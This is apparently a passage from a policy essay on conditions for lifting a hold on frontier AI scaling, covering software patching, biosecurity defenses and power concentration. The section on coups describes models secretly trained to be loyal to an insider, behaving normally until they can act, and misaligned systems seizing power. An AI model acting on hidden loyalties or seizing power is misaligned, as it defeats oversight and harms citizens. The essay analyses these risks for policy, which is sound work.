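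It is much less clear when an open-weight model will match Mythos Preview. Counting four to seven months from April 7 gives a date between August and November 2026, but AISI warned that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat Mythos Preview's unusually large jump. Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, beat GLM-5.2 but was still well behind the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

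### A patching example

Suppose a patch for a serious flaw comes out on the first day of the buffer, and operators patch half of the remaining exposed systems every 30 days. After *t* days, the unpatched share is (1/2)^(*t*/30). If halving takes 90 days, the share is (1/2)^(*t*/90). These rates are illustrative. AISI's four and seven months are roughly 120 and 210 days.

| Time to patch half of the remaining systems | Unpatched after 120 days | Unpatched after 210 days |
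|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 6% | Under 1% |
| 90 days | 40% | 20% |

The faster operators would be nearly finished by the end of a seven-month buffer. The slower ones would still have a fifth of their systems exposed and would need about 600 days to get below 1%.

Even the first row is optimistic, because someone has to find the flaw and write a patch before operators can install it. If that takes 60 days, operators have only 60 of the first 120 days to install the patch, and the faster ones still have 25% of their systems unpatched after 120 days. After 210 days, 3% are still unpatched.

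The formula also assumes that the last systems are as easy to patch as the first. The last ones are often old machines that no one can safely switch off, or whose manufacturer no longer exists, so the curve would flatten well above zero.

### What a hold adds to the buffer

Without a hold, defenders have to prepare for AI models whose hacking abilities keep improving. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks frontier models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate it would grow almost sixfold in a year, and newer models have since exceeded the projection. A hold would stop most of this growth at the frontier, although better tools for directing existing models could still produce some.

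How much time defenders gain from a hold on scaling depends on who joins it. For example, leading developers might be four months from the next level of hacking ability, and open-weight developers six months behind them. Defenders could then use that ability from month 4, and attackers would have it in month 10. If everyone observes a 12-month hold, those dates move to months 16 and 22, which gives defenders an extra year before attackers have it.

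If the open-weight developers ignore the hold, attackers could still have the new capability in month 10. Defenders would gain no time and would lose the six months in which only they had the stronger model. Attackers would probably get the capability somewhat later than that, because developers who train on the leaders' outputs or copy their published methods would slow down too. But with a lag of four to seven months, the lead may not last a year.

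Even a hold that everyone observes does not stop today's capabilities from spreading, because developers below the ceiling can still reach it. In the slower patching example, a fifth of systems are still unpatched after seven months, when attackers may have open-weight models as strong as the current frontier. Those systems would be exposed even during the hold. To protect them, an agreement would also have to keep developers from publishing the weights of models near the ceiling, at least until operators had installed the most important patches.

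### Whether defense can ever be complete

A program that never changes contains a finite number of flaws, so in principle someone could find and fix them all. Anthropic hopes developers will get close to this by using models to catch bugs before they release software, and it thinks this could give defenders a permanent advantage. Developers could also use AI to rewrite old programs in memory-safe languages, which rule out a common type of flaw.

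But programmers keep adding code, and stronger models find flaws in code that people thought was secure. Mythos Preview found one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It also found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. In April the model had already found flaws in every major browser, yet by October an unreleased Claude model had found many more in Google's Chrome. According to Kumari, in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari*, Google assigned them 62 identifiers and patched them. Thirteen of the flaws could have let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox.

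An exit condition that required flawless software would keep the hold in place forever. It would also let the slowest operator block scaling for everyone. A realistic condition would name the systems whose failure could kill people or stop essential services, and would require their operators to install urgent patches within a set time. It could also require protection that works without a patch, such as multi-factor authentication and logs for detecting intruders. Disconnecting a hospital scanner from the internet might be enough if nobody can patch it.

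The condition should depend more on how fast flaws are patched than on the size of the backlog, because penalizing a long list of known flaws would give people a reason to stop looking for them. Between early September and November 2, the number of patched flaws on Anthropic's dashboard rose from 421 to 629, while the number of candidate flaws rose by 11,813, or about 57 for every new patch. Many of the candidates will turn out to be trivial or duplicates, but as long as finding flaws is so much faster than fixing them, the size of the backlog depends mainly on how hard people look.

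### Whether defenders need stronger models

The Firefox and Chrome results are good evidence for an objection to holding models back at all. If a stronger model finds flaws that a weaker one misses, defenders with only current models can't prepare for attackers with next-generation ones. On this view, a hold denies defenders the models they need to build the defenses required for lifting it.

The objection matters less while nobody has the stronger model. Attackers limited to current models will miss many of the flaws that defenders miss, and patching is the bottleneck for now. Many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to write patches, and money would help with the remaining patching. Anthropic has set up a $35 million fund for open-source security (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

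The objection becomes much stronger when the hold is about to end, because no one can patch a flaw that only the next model can find. The best answer is to divide the condition into two stages. Before developers train the next model, operators of essential systems would show that they can install urgent patches quickly and contain an intruder. Developers would then train the model and give it only to defenders, as Anthropic did in April. They would not release its hacking ability generally until those operators had patched the most serious flaws it found. Toner is skeptical that using the best models against weaker ones is enough by itself, which is another reason to require the slower, ordinary work on patching and containment first.

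The danger of this arrangement is that someone could steal a model that can break into systems nobody has yet patched. The risk grows with the number of people who have access, but keeping that number small leaves other organizations unprotected. In May, Representative Josh Gottheimer urged Anthropic to let its partners warn others about urgent risks, and Quartz (2026) reports that the company loosened its rules on sharing findings. By June, Anthropic had admitted about 200 organizations to Glasswing, but it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced tools.

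## Biosecurity defenses as a condition

Most defenses against disease are physical, so someone has to manufacture them, deliver them and persuade people to use them, whereas a software company can copy a patch to millions of computers at almost no cost. DNA companies, water utilities, hospitals, schools, drug makers and health ministries each control some of these defenses, and nobody can order all of them to be ready by a given date. A released pathogen also copies itself, spreads and evolves. As Anthropic notes, a small failure of defense can therefore become a large one without further action by the attacker.

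AI may help attackers more than defenders. The blogger oliviahelens, who helped write the biological part of the Institute for Progress' 23 recommendations, repeats its argument that models can supply the information and practical know-how that attackers mainly lack, but not the factories and infrastructure that defenders mainly lack. If that is right, the adaptation buffer could run out years before the defenses are finished.

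### Screening DNA orders

Researchers order synthetic DNA online from companies that make it to their specification. Companies that screen orders compare each one with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. They can then refuse the order or report it. According to the Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), the think tank and its research partners assessed more than 200 other places to intervene and found none as promising as DNA synthesis. Nearly every route to an engineered pathogen needs synthetic DNA, and only about 200 companies worldwide sell it in gene-length pieces.

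Many leading companies have screened voluntarily for over a decade. Others don't, because screening costs money and mostly benefits people outside the company. A 2025 study suggested that many suppliers had shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks. Its methods were controversial, but the institute says several unpublished studies support the general finding.

On November 5, 2026, the White House replaced a 2024 framework with a stricter DNA screening policy. The nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.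 The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the suppliers and their screening tools. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The rules exempt private buyers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told Science that they also cover new benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA inside a laboratory, but not the many machines already in use, in an interview summarized in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方, 2026). Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work. Two bills in Congress could extend screening to private buyers. Senator Tom Cotton introduced one in January, according to *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026). NTI wants Congress to combine the bills and pass the result early in 2027, with binding rules a year later. Even on that schedule, American suppliers wouldn't have to screen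 every order until 2028.

DNA synthesis screening has the clearest threshold of any biological defense. By 2030, the Institute for Progress wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants bad actors to be unable to tell which suppliers screen, and legitimate customers to still get DNA cheaply and easily. The 80% target is based partly on a model of how an attacker would respond to screening. In that model, raising coverage from 10% to 20% made almost no difference to security, but security improved quickly once coverage passed 50 to 60%.

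ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* warns that, under partial coverage, one poorly regulated supplier can become a loophole for everyone. The institute answers that an attacker who can't tell which suppliers screen risks an investigation with every order. It cites LoJack, a hidden tracking device that sharply reduced car theft in American cities even though fewer than 2% of cars had one. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because car thieves steal many cars and give the police many chances to catch them, whereas a bioterrorist may need to succeed only once. If 80% of suppliers screen and 90% of those do it well, 28% of all suppliers would still miss a dangerous order (1 − 0.8 × 0.9). The target therefore depends heavily on deterrence and on records that investigators can use afterwards.

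No single country can meet it either. The United States has 25% of gene-length suppliers, China 33% and the European Union 11%. Perfect compliance in all three would cover only 69%, so just over a third of the suppliers elsewhere would have to screen too. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that rules on access to the US market could spread screening abroad without a treaty. The Institute for Progress spoke to a German supplier that had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US grants. ChinaTalk proposes putting screening on the agenda of the US-China AI talks, since neither government has a strong reason to oppose it. That makes it a more realistic international condition than settling the two countries' AI rivalry.

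A supplier that passed a test might fail it a year later. In October 2025, researchers reported that some AI-redesigned protein sequences could evade screening software in computer-based tests, though they didn't show that the designs would be dangerous. Screening companies shipped fixes before the paper appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, write that AI agents may have made many current screening procedures inadequate without further fixes. They work for Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that has championed screening, but they accept that screening could become less robust than they had hoped. An exit condition based on screening would need a fresh test for each new generation of models.

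### Detecting an outbreak early

An ordinary laboratory test can detect only a particular pathogen. Metagenomic sequencing reads the genetic material of everything in a sample, so it can reveal a pathogen that nobody was looking for. The United States already monitors wastewater, travelers and patients for pathogens. The Institute for Progress recommends that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention spend $80 million a year to add metagenomic sequencing to this monitoring.

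Early warning matters because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every four days, detecting the outbreak two weeks sooner means starting the response with about one-eleventh as many people infected (2^3.5 ≈ 11).

Neither this recommendation nor Anthropic's similar proposal specifies how quickly the system should raise an alarm or how much of the population it should cover. A government could set both figures and test whether the system meets them by adding harmless genetic markers to some samples without telling the laboratories which samples have them. Because the sampling networks already exist, a first version might take only a year or two once funded. Officials would also have to show that they would act on an alarm, which no laboratory test can establish.

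### Respirators and indoor air

A good respirator filters airborne particles whatever pathogen they carry, so a government can buy respirators before it knows which pathogen it will face. Anthropic recommends stockpiling reusable respirators for essential workers and keeping the capacity to manufacture more. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to fund the Strategic National Stockpile, a federal reserve of emergency medical supplies, so that respirators are ready on the first day of a pandemic. It also wants funding for factories that stay ready to increase production.

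These proposals don't give a number either. A reasonable threshold would be one properly fitted respirator for every worker needed to keep hospitals, power, water and food supplies running, plus a drill showing that the workers can get them within days. Budgets and manufacturing determine how long this takes. Congress could probably get the respirators without a better AI model, within a couple of years, if it wanted them.

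Cleaning the air protects people who aren't wearing respirators. Buildings can use ventilation and filters, and researchers are studying glycol vapors and far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that disables microbes. The Institute for Progress recommends large trials of both newer methods, followed by updates to ASHRAE Standard 241, which engineers use to control the spread of airborne infections in buildings. Congress would then give building owners incentives to buy the equipment.

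Trials mostly have to come before standards, and standards before installation, which depends on a very large number of building owners. Most ordinary buildings would probably not have the newer equipment for a decade or more. A condition limited to hospitals, transit hubs and essential utilities would be more realistic. Inspectors could measure how much clean air each building supplies per person, which would be better evidence than proof of purchase.

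### Vaccines and treatments

Vaccines and treatments can end a pandemic that the other defenses only slow down. According to the Institute for Progress, the COVID-19 vaccine rollout was the fastest in history, yet low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage. The institute expects new countermeasures to take years to develop and deploy even if AI speeds up the research.

Governments can prepare parts of a pandemic response in advance. Anthropic recommends adaptable manufacturing, stocks of precursors and clinical trial protocols agreed before an emergency. It also wants more research on broad-spectrum antivirals, which work against many viruses, so that doctors might have a treatment for a new virus before researchers have fully studied it. Because such drugs sell poorly between pandemics, the Institute for Progress wants the government to promise in advance to buy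 them.

A government could base a threshold on a drill in which it gives manufacturers the genetic sequence of an unfamiliar virus and times how long they take to produce vaccine doses ready for a human trial. It could also require contracts for a stated number of doses per month. But the drill wouldn't measure how long a real trial would take or how many people would accept the vaccine.

### Where AI could save time

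AI can already make some of this work cheaper. In one study cited by the Institute for Progress, checking a customer ordering DNA cost $1.18 with AI and $14.04 with a human reviewer, and the AI was at least as accurate. In an experiment described by Hindustan Times, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and cut the cost of producing a test protein from $698 to $422 per gram, though people still had to keep the laboratory running.

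| Defense | Work AI could shorten | Work that would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Checking customers, recognizing redesigned sequences | Passing laws, setting standards, securing old synthesizers |
| Early detection | Searching sequencing data for unfamiliar pathogens | Setting up sampling sites and laboratories |
| Respirators | Very little | Funding, manufacturing, fitting |
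| Indoor air | Some design work | Safety trials, building standards, installation |
| Vaccines and treatments | Finding and designing candidates | Human trials, approval, manufacturing, delivery |

A capability hold would therefore interfere less with biological defense than with cyber defense. Most of the slow work needs officials, factories and trial volunteers, and current models can do much of the rest. Drug discovery is the main exception, since a stronger model might find an antiviral that current ones miss.

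### Evidence that AI increases the threat

The best experimental evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers (programs that detect dangerous requests) switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modeled laboratory work with viruses. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

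Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also progressed further in 21 of 22 monitored steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they devised after seeing the results, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

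The trial can rule out very large effects for novices using those models, but not moderate ones. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group to complete the core tasks. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The design also makes the result hard to apply to a real attack. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which made their task easier than an attacker's. But real attackers might have more skill, better models and more practice in using them.

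A later analysis by researchers at SecureBio and RAND makes the result less reassuring. They read participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. If novices had failed only because they lacked hands-on laboratory skill, better models might not help them much. But developers can fix bad advice, and the Institute for Progress says that frontier models have continued to improve on every biology benchmark, including tests of practical troubleshooting.

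Developers have judged some newer models more dangerous. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June 2026, said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, though Anthropic didn't think the model had crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic at first prevented Fable from answering any biology-related question, according to oliviahelens. It relaxed some of these restrictions as its classifiers improved, which reduced the number of blocked or redirected biology requests by about 85%.

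These assessments are consistent with the trial, because Anthropic was worried about well-resourced attackers using a 2026 model, whereas Hong and colleagues studied novices using models from 2025. A company can assess a new model within weeks, but it is judging what the model might enable, not measuring how often people succeed with it. Outsiders also have trouble checking that judgment, since SecureBio can't publish its review without Anthropic's approval. Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with 2026 models. A government could do so during a hold and would learn more from it than from another benchmark.

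### Exit condition or parallel duty

These defenses are worth building however AI develops, but that alone doesn't justify keeping AI scaling paused until they are finished.

Let *b* be the yearly chance of a catastrophic deliberate outbreak with today's models. Suppose stronger models multiply that chance by *m*, and finished defenses prevent a fraction *r* of the catastrophes. Scaling adds (*m* − 1)*b* to the yearly risk if it happens before the defenses are ready, and (1 − *r*)(*m* − 1)*b* if it happens afterwards. With illustrative values of 0.1% for *b*, 2 for *m* and 0.8 for *r*, the increases are 0.1 and 0.02 percentage points. If *m* is 1 instead, a hold on scaling doesn't reduce the risk, but the defenses still reduce it by 0.08 percentage points a year.

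There is therefore a case for building the defenses even if AI adds nothing to the threat, but the case for making them an exit condition depends on *m*, which nobody knows. The trial's figure of 1.4 concerns novices' success at laboratory tasks, not the chance that someone carries out an attack, so it isn't an estimate of *m*. The Institute for Progress also says there are no known cases of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon. On this view, governments should start building the defenses at once, as a parallel duty rather than an exit condition.

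The argument for an exit condition is that uncertainty about *m* is no reason to assume it is small. A pandemic could kill millions of people, so even a small increase in its probability may be worth a long wait. Developers also can't recall an open-weight model after learning that it is dangerous. And governments have not built these defenses, though they have been worth having for a long time. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts how the synthesis of poliovirus in 2002 made the risk from synthetic DNA plain. Twenty-four years later, the Institute for Progress counts fewer than 50 people worldwide working full-time on securing the DNA supply, and the new US policy arrived 15 months after its deadline.

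This history is good evidence that voluntary effort is too slow. It is weaker evidence for holding back AI scaling, because the new policy attaches its condition to research grants and penalizes the people who buy DNA. AI executives had also supported a mandate without a hold to motivate them. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the June letter, reproduced in GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*, that asked lawmakers to make screening compulsory. A law that binds DNA suppliers would probably achieve more than a hold that gives AI companies a reason to lobby for such a law.

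Any biological exit condition would fit the release of models better than their training, as with other misuse by customers. Restrictions like Fable's wouldn't last on an open-weight model, so developers might have to keep the weights of models with dangerous biological abilities private until suppliers passed the screening tests, early detection was working and essential workers had respirators. The weights could still be stolen in the meantime. Cleaner air in ordinary buildings and faster vaccines would be parallel duties rather than conditions for release, because cleaner air depends on too many building owners and faster vaccines on too many years of trials.

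Even the shorter list would take time. The Institute for Progress hopes to reach its screening targets by 2030, three years or more after the end of 2026. That is much longer than the extra year or two Amodei wanted for safety research.

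## Institutions that keep power distributed

Suppose researchers have solved alignment, and one company has the only AI systems that outperform people at nearly all intellectual work. The systems do exactly what the company's chief executive wants. Hospitals have installed their security patches, and respirators are stockpiled in warehouses. The chief executive then decides she wants to choose the country's next president.

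With today's technology she would need many accomplices. Engineers would have to build her tools, lawyers would have to find ways around the law, and police officers would eventually have to protect her from people who objected. Any of them could refuse, resign or call a journalist. The 1,224 employees who signed the July letter about slowing down had some influence because their companies needed them to build the next model. If AI systems did that work, a chief executive could ignore such a letter with little risk.

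The same systems would be just as dangerous under a president or a general, and better alignment would only make them more reliable tools for abusing power. Some writers therefore want a political condition on resuming AI scaling. Scher and colleagues, for example, thought world leaders might want progress on addressing the concentration of power before they ended a halt. Three accounts from early 2025 describe how the people who control the strongest systems could stop being accountable to anyone else.

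### Coups without accomplices

Anyone who wants to seize a country has always needed other people's cooperation. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could remove that need. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI developer could train a model to be secretly loyal to them, and the model would behave normally until it had a chance to help them. Or a small group could keep exclusive access to AI that was far better at strategy, hacking or weapons design than anything its opponents had.

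In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that safeguards against coups would also give some protection against rogue AI if developers have only mostly solved alignment. People who use AI to seize power have to trust it, because they can't easily have humans controlling it at the same time, so they would make it very easy for a misaligned system to seize power for itself.

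The best objection to the idea that an AI company's chief executive could seize power is that she has no army. The leading companies are now so close in capability that her opponents would have systems nearly as good as hers, and the government could cut off the electricity to her data centers. She would need a long lead over other companies and machines that could use force, at a time when nobody else had such machines.

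This is a good reason to doubt that a company could carry out a coup soon, but a weaker reason to doubt that a head of government could. A head of government already commands an army and can keep the data centers running. He only has to replace the people who would refuse an unlawful order, and the drone army Amodei imagines would replace them.

### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. In their account, institutions serve people partly because people can steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or shopping elsewhere, and partly because institutions need people's work. The second reason is easy to overlook because institutions have always needed that work. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to paying for labor for over a century, and consumers,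 who get most of their money from working, account for about 70% of spending. A state needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Even a totalitarian government can't treat its security forces too badly, because they might overthrow it or let someone else do so.

If AI can do this work better and more cheaply, every company and ministry has a reason to replace people, and those that keep them fall behind. Governments and public opinion might resist, but companies can spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising, which weakens the resistance and brings further profits. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to draft laws and interpret existing ones. At every step, each AI system could be doing just what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore conclude that aligning individual systems is not enough, and admit that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping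 the process.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this story includes only feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out people organizing against the loss of their jobs and influence. He argues that people respond to what they believe is happening, and that their response changes the outcome. A bank can fail merely because its customers expect it to. Similarly, fear of advanced AI could produce political movements, bans and conflict well before the technology does what people fear.

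He is right that a society is unlikely to become powerless without resisting, but resistance can fail. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and a mass protest works partly because the police might refuse to break it up. If AI can replace both workers and police, resistance is more likely to succeed before it does. His objection makes gradual disempowerment less certain, but it gives people a reason to settle the rules before the next models exist. It also suggests that lifting a hold abruptly could be dangerous, because the announcement alone could set off the conflict he describes.

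### States that stop needing taxpayers

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) focus on what governments and companies gain from investing in people. A state funded by taxes on wages and ordinary businesses has reason to build schools, protect property and keep people healthy. A state funded by oil has less reason to, because its revenue doesn't depend on an educated population. Political scientists call the poor results of many such states the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect that governments would lose interest in schools in the same way if most public revenue came from AI companies that employed hardly anyone.

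They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, got 11.5% of its revenue from corporate taxes. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75%. They write that the curse will be taking hold when other countries' revenue looks more like this. But Norway is a poor warning sign, because it is also their best example of a country that escaped the curse. Its sovereign wealth fund holds over $300,000 per citizen, and it has the world's second-highest score on the Human Development Index, a measure of health, education and income.

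The main objection, which Norway also illustrates, is that the source of a state's money doesn't determine how it treats people. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109 over the same period. Voting can also protect people whose work the state doesn't need. Democracies spend heavily on pensioners, who vote but no longer earn wages.

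Drago and Laine answer that Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest bureaucracy when it found oil. Oman's rulers, they argue, spent money on their people because they feared a revolt, and a government with AI surveillance and autonomous drones might have no such fear. Pensioners vote in countries that still depend on other people's work, so their success is weak evidence about a country that depends on nobody's. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) argues more broadly that modern democracy grew out of an unusual set of conditions, which may not last.

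The oil states also provide the best historical evidence for a political exit condition. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that states that were already fairly democratic avoided the damage. This suggests that strong institutions have to be in place before the wealth arrives. The evidence is only an analogy, however. AI could do the work of officials and soldiers, which oil cannot, so its effect could be much worse. A government that foresees the danger might also prepare for it better than the oil states did.

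A capability hold would reduce some of these dangers more than others. A coup depends on having the strongest systems, so limiting those systems reduces the danger directly. Gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse depend more on how widely AI is used. Companies and governments could keep replacing people with current models throughout a hold, though presumably not as many as with stronger ones.

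### Candidate conditions

These accounts suggest five conditions that an agreement or law could set for resuming scaling. An outsider could check part of each condition, but people would still dispute other parts.

| Condition | What an outsider could check | What people would still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on who may command frontier systems | Whether one person can carry out a forbidden order in a drill | Which orders to forbid, and how much power to give a president |
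| Independent checks for hidden loyalties | How many deliberately planted loyalties the auditors find | How many misses are acceptable |
| Shared access | How long outsiders wait for a model that the developer already uses | Who should have access |
| Shared economic gains | How much income from AI reaches the public | What share is fair |
| Public consent | The result of a vote | Whose vote counts, and how large a majority is enough |

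Rules about who can command a frontier model are the easiest to write. A law could forbid anyone acting alone to retrain the model, remove its safeguards or give it to the security forces, and could require approval from people in separate institutions. Inspectors could then test the rule by having a senior executive try to break it without warning the staff. Few current proposals go this far. Anthropic's June framework would require developers to protect their models against insiders as well as outsiders, and would stop officials from misusing their power to block a model. But its four catastrophic risks do not include a developer or government seizing power.

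A drill can show that the rule works at the time, but not that a popular leader will respect it later or that a legislature will refuse to change it for him.

To measure how well auditors detect hidden loyalties, one team could plant them in some copies of a model, and a second team could try to identify those copies without being told which they were. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone has corrupted the real model, and the auditors find 90% of corrupted models and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance falls to about 0.5% (0.005 ÷ 0.955). But the 90% comes from loyalties that cooperative colleagues planted, whereas a real plotter would know the auditors' methods and would try to build a loyalty that they couldn't detect.

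The auditors also need the right instructions. If an audit like Apollo's at OpenAI looked only for models working against the company's intentions, it might miss a model secretly loyal to the company's head, especially if that person had set those intentions.

Shared access is meant to ensure that no single group has the strongest systems to itself. OpenAI makes a commercial version of this argument, saying that competition helps prevent a concentration of power and that it doesn't want a race with one winner. Competition gives customers a choice, but the competing companies could all serve the same government, and none of them has to listen to people who aren't customers. A stricter condition would require that courts, legislatures and independent evaluators have access to models as strong as those the executive branch uses. Publishing the weights would give access to far more people, but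 these would include the attackers whom cyber and biological defenses are supposed to stop. Drago and Laine, who want AI in the hands of ordinary people, accept that the world has to strengthen its defenses for this to be safe.

Amodei also wants the financial benefits of AI to be "broadly shared," but the announcement of his company's economic proposals gives no figure. Statisticians could track the share of income that goes to wages or, as Kulveit and colleagues suggest, the share of GDP that goes to AI, but they can't calculate how much sharing would be fair. Even generous payments might not keep power distributed. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if people live on money from the state instead of paying taxes to it, the state gains economic power over them. A country could meet a condition on shared gains while its citizens lost the influence it was meant to protect. Payments that officials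 couldn't easily withdraw, such as dividends from shares citizens own, would be less risky.

A joint hold with China restricts the choice further. Beijing won't agree to an exit condition that requires competitive elections or independent courts, and an American president might not want foreigners to judge American courts either. Rules on command and audits for hidden loyalties have a better chance, since no government wants AI systems that are secretly loyal to its generals or companies. These measures would protect Chinese leaders from a coup without protecting Chinese citizens from those leaders, so the political conditions both sides could accept would cover only some of the dangers in the thought experiment.

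### Public consent and the polls

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for "strong public buy-in" but doesn't define it. In *AGI and Democracy*, a Harvard policy brief, Lazar and Pascal ask whether democracies should allow the pursuit of AGI at all. They argue that the public may lose the chance to shape the agenda if it doesn't do so now. On that view, people have to consent to the goal itself as well as to the date on which scaling resumes.

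80,000 Hours reports that two thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast, but it doesn't name the pollster or give the wording of the question. Even a perfect survey with that result would reveal little about the conditions under which the public would support resuming AI scaling. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want a stop to frontier model training, fewer chatbots in schools, or more protection for office workers. The result also doesn't show what would change their minds, or whether they would still want a slowdown if it delayed a cancer drug.

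A poll's wording could easily reverse its apparent result. Suppose that, out of 100 voters, 35 never want scaling to resume, 35 want it to resume once independent evaluators approve, and 30 want it to resume immediately. If asked whether the hold should continue for now, 70 would say yes. If asked whether scaling should resume once evaluators approve, 65 would say yes. Both results are accurate, so each side could claim strong public support.

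Sampling error is a smaller problem, since a result of two thirds in a random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points. A larger worry is that opinions about an unfamiliar technology may not be stable. Jedlička notes that the media expose the public to prominent AI experts whose views range from very optimistic to very pessimistic. Support for resuming could collapse after one AI-enabled attack or rise after one medical breakthrough. AI may also influence people's answers, since many now get information and advice from models whose developers would profit if scaling resumed. A survey of Americans also leaves out about 96% of the people the next models could affect.

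A vote would be better evidence of consent than a poll. After the evaluators publish their findings, a legislature could vote on one specific step, such as a single increase in the capability limit, and voters could later punish its members for a bad decision. A referendum would measure consent more directly, though voters would have less time than legislators to study the evidence. The result of either vote would be a matter of fact, but whether it gave anyone the right to expose people in other countries to the risk would remain a political question.

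Voters could also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, such as dislike of the companies' owners. That refusal would be a mistake if consent is a test of readiness, but it would have to be accepted if consent is a right. An agreement that includes this condition needs to specify which is meant. If consent is a right, further safety research is not guaranteed to end the hold, because voters would be free to refuse regardless of the evidence.

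### How a hold could concentrate power

Drago and Laine share most of these fears about power, but they oppose a pause. They argue that locking down AI, pausing it or centralizing it would each concentrate a great deal of power in a few hands, and that this is the most likely way to cause the intelligence curse. A pause could concentrate power by protecting the companies already at the frontier or by creating a powerful authority.

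Companies at the frontier would keep their customers, chips and money during a hold, and no newcomer could beat them with a stronger model. They would also have the staff and lawyers to satisfy regulators, which a small rival might lack. If they had unreleased models stronger than those available to the public, they would keep that advantage for as long as the hold lasted.

An authority would have to decide who may train what. Drago and Laine cite a proposal by the campaign group PauseAI for a global body that could overrule individual countries and decide when anyone may train a model with more than a billion parameters. GPT-2, a model from 2019, was larger than that. PauseAI concedes that centralizing AI might make a takeover more likely to succeed by creating a "single point of failure." Some treaty proposals make a joint international project a condition for moving beyond a halt. Such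 a project would centralize power further, because one organization would both control the strongest systems and decide whether anyone else could build them, which is close to the situation in the thought experiment.

The worry that temporary powers last has some historical basis. Lenin's followers expected the state to wither away after the revolution, but the concentrated power went to Stalin. Drago and Laine also cite the economic historian Robert Higgs, who argued that governments gain powers in a crisis and don't fully give them up afterwards. They think an AI-caused disaster would make such powers politically possible, so they prefer to prevent one with better defenses and then spread AI widely.

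A political exit condition could make this worse. The authority would stay in power until it judged that power was sufficiently distributed, so an official who wanted to keep the job could always justify staying by claiming that some court or newspaper wasn't independent enough.

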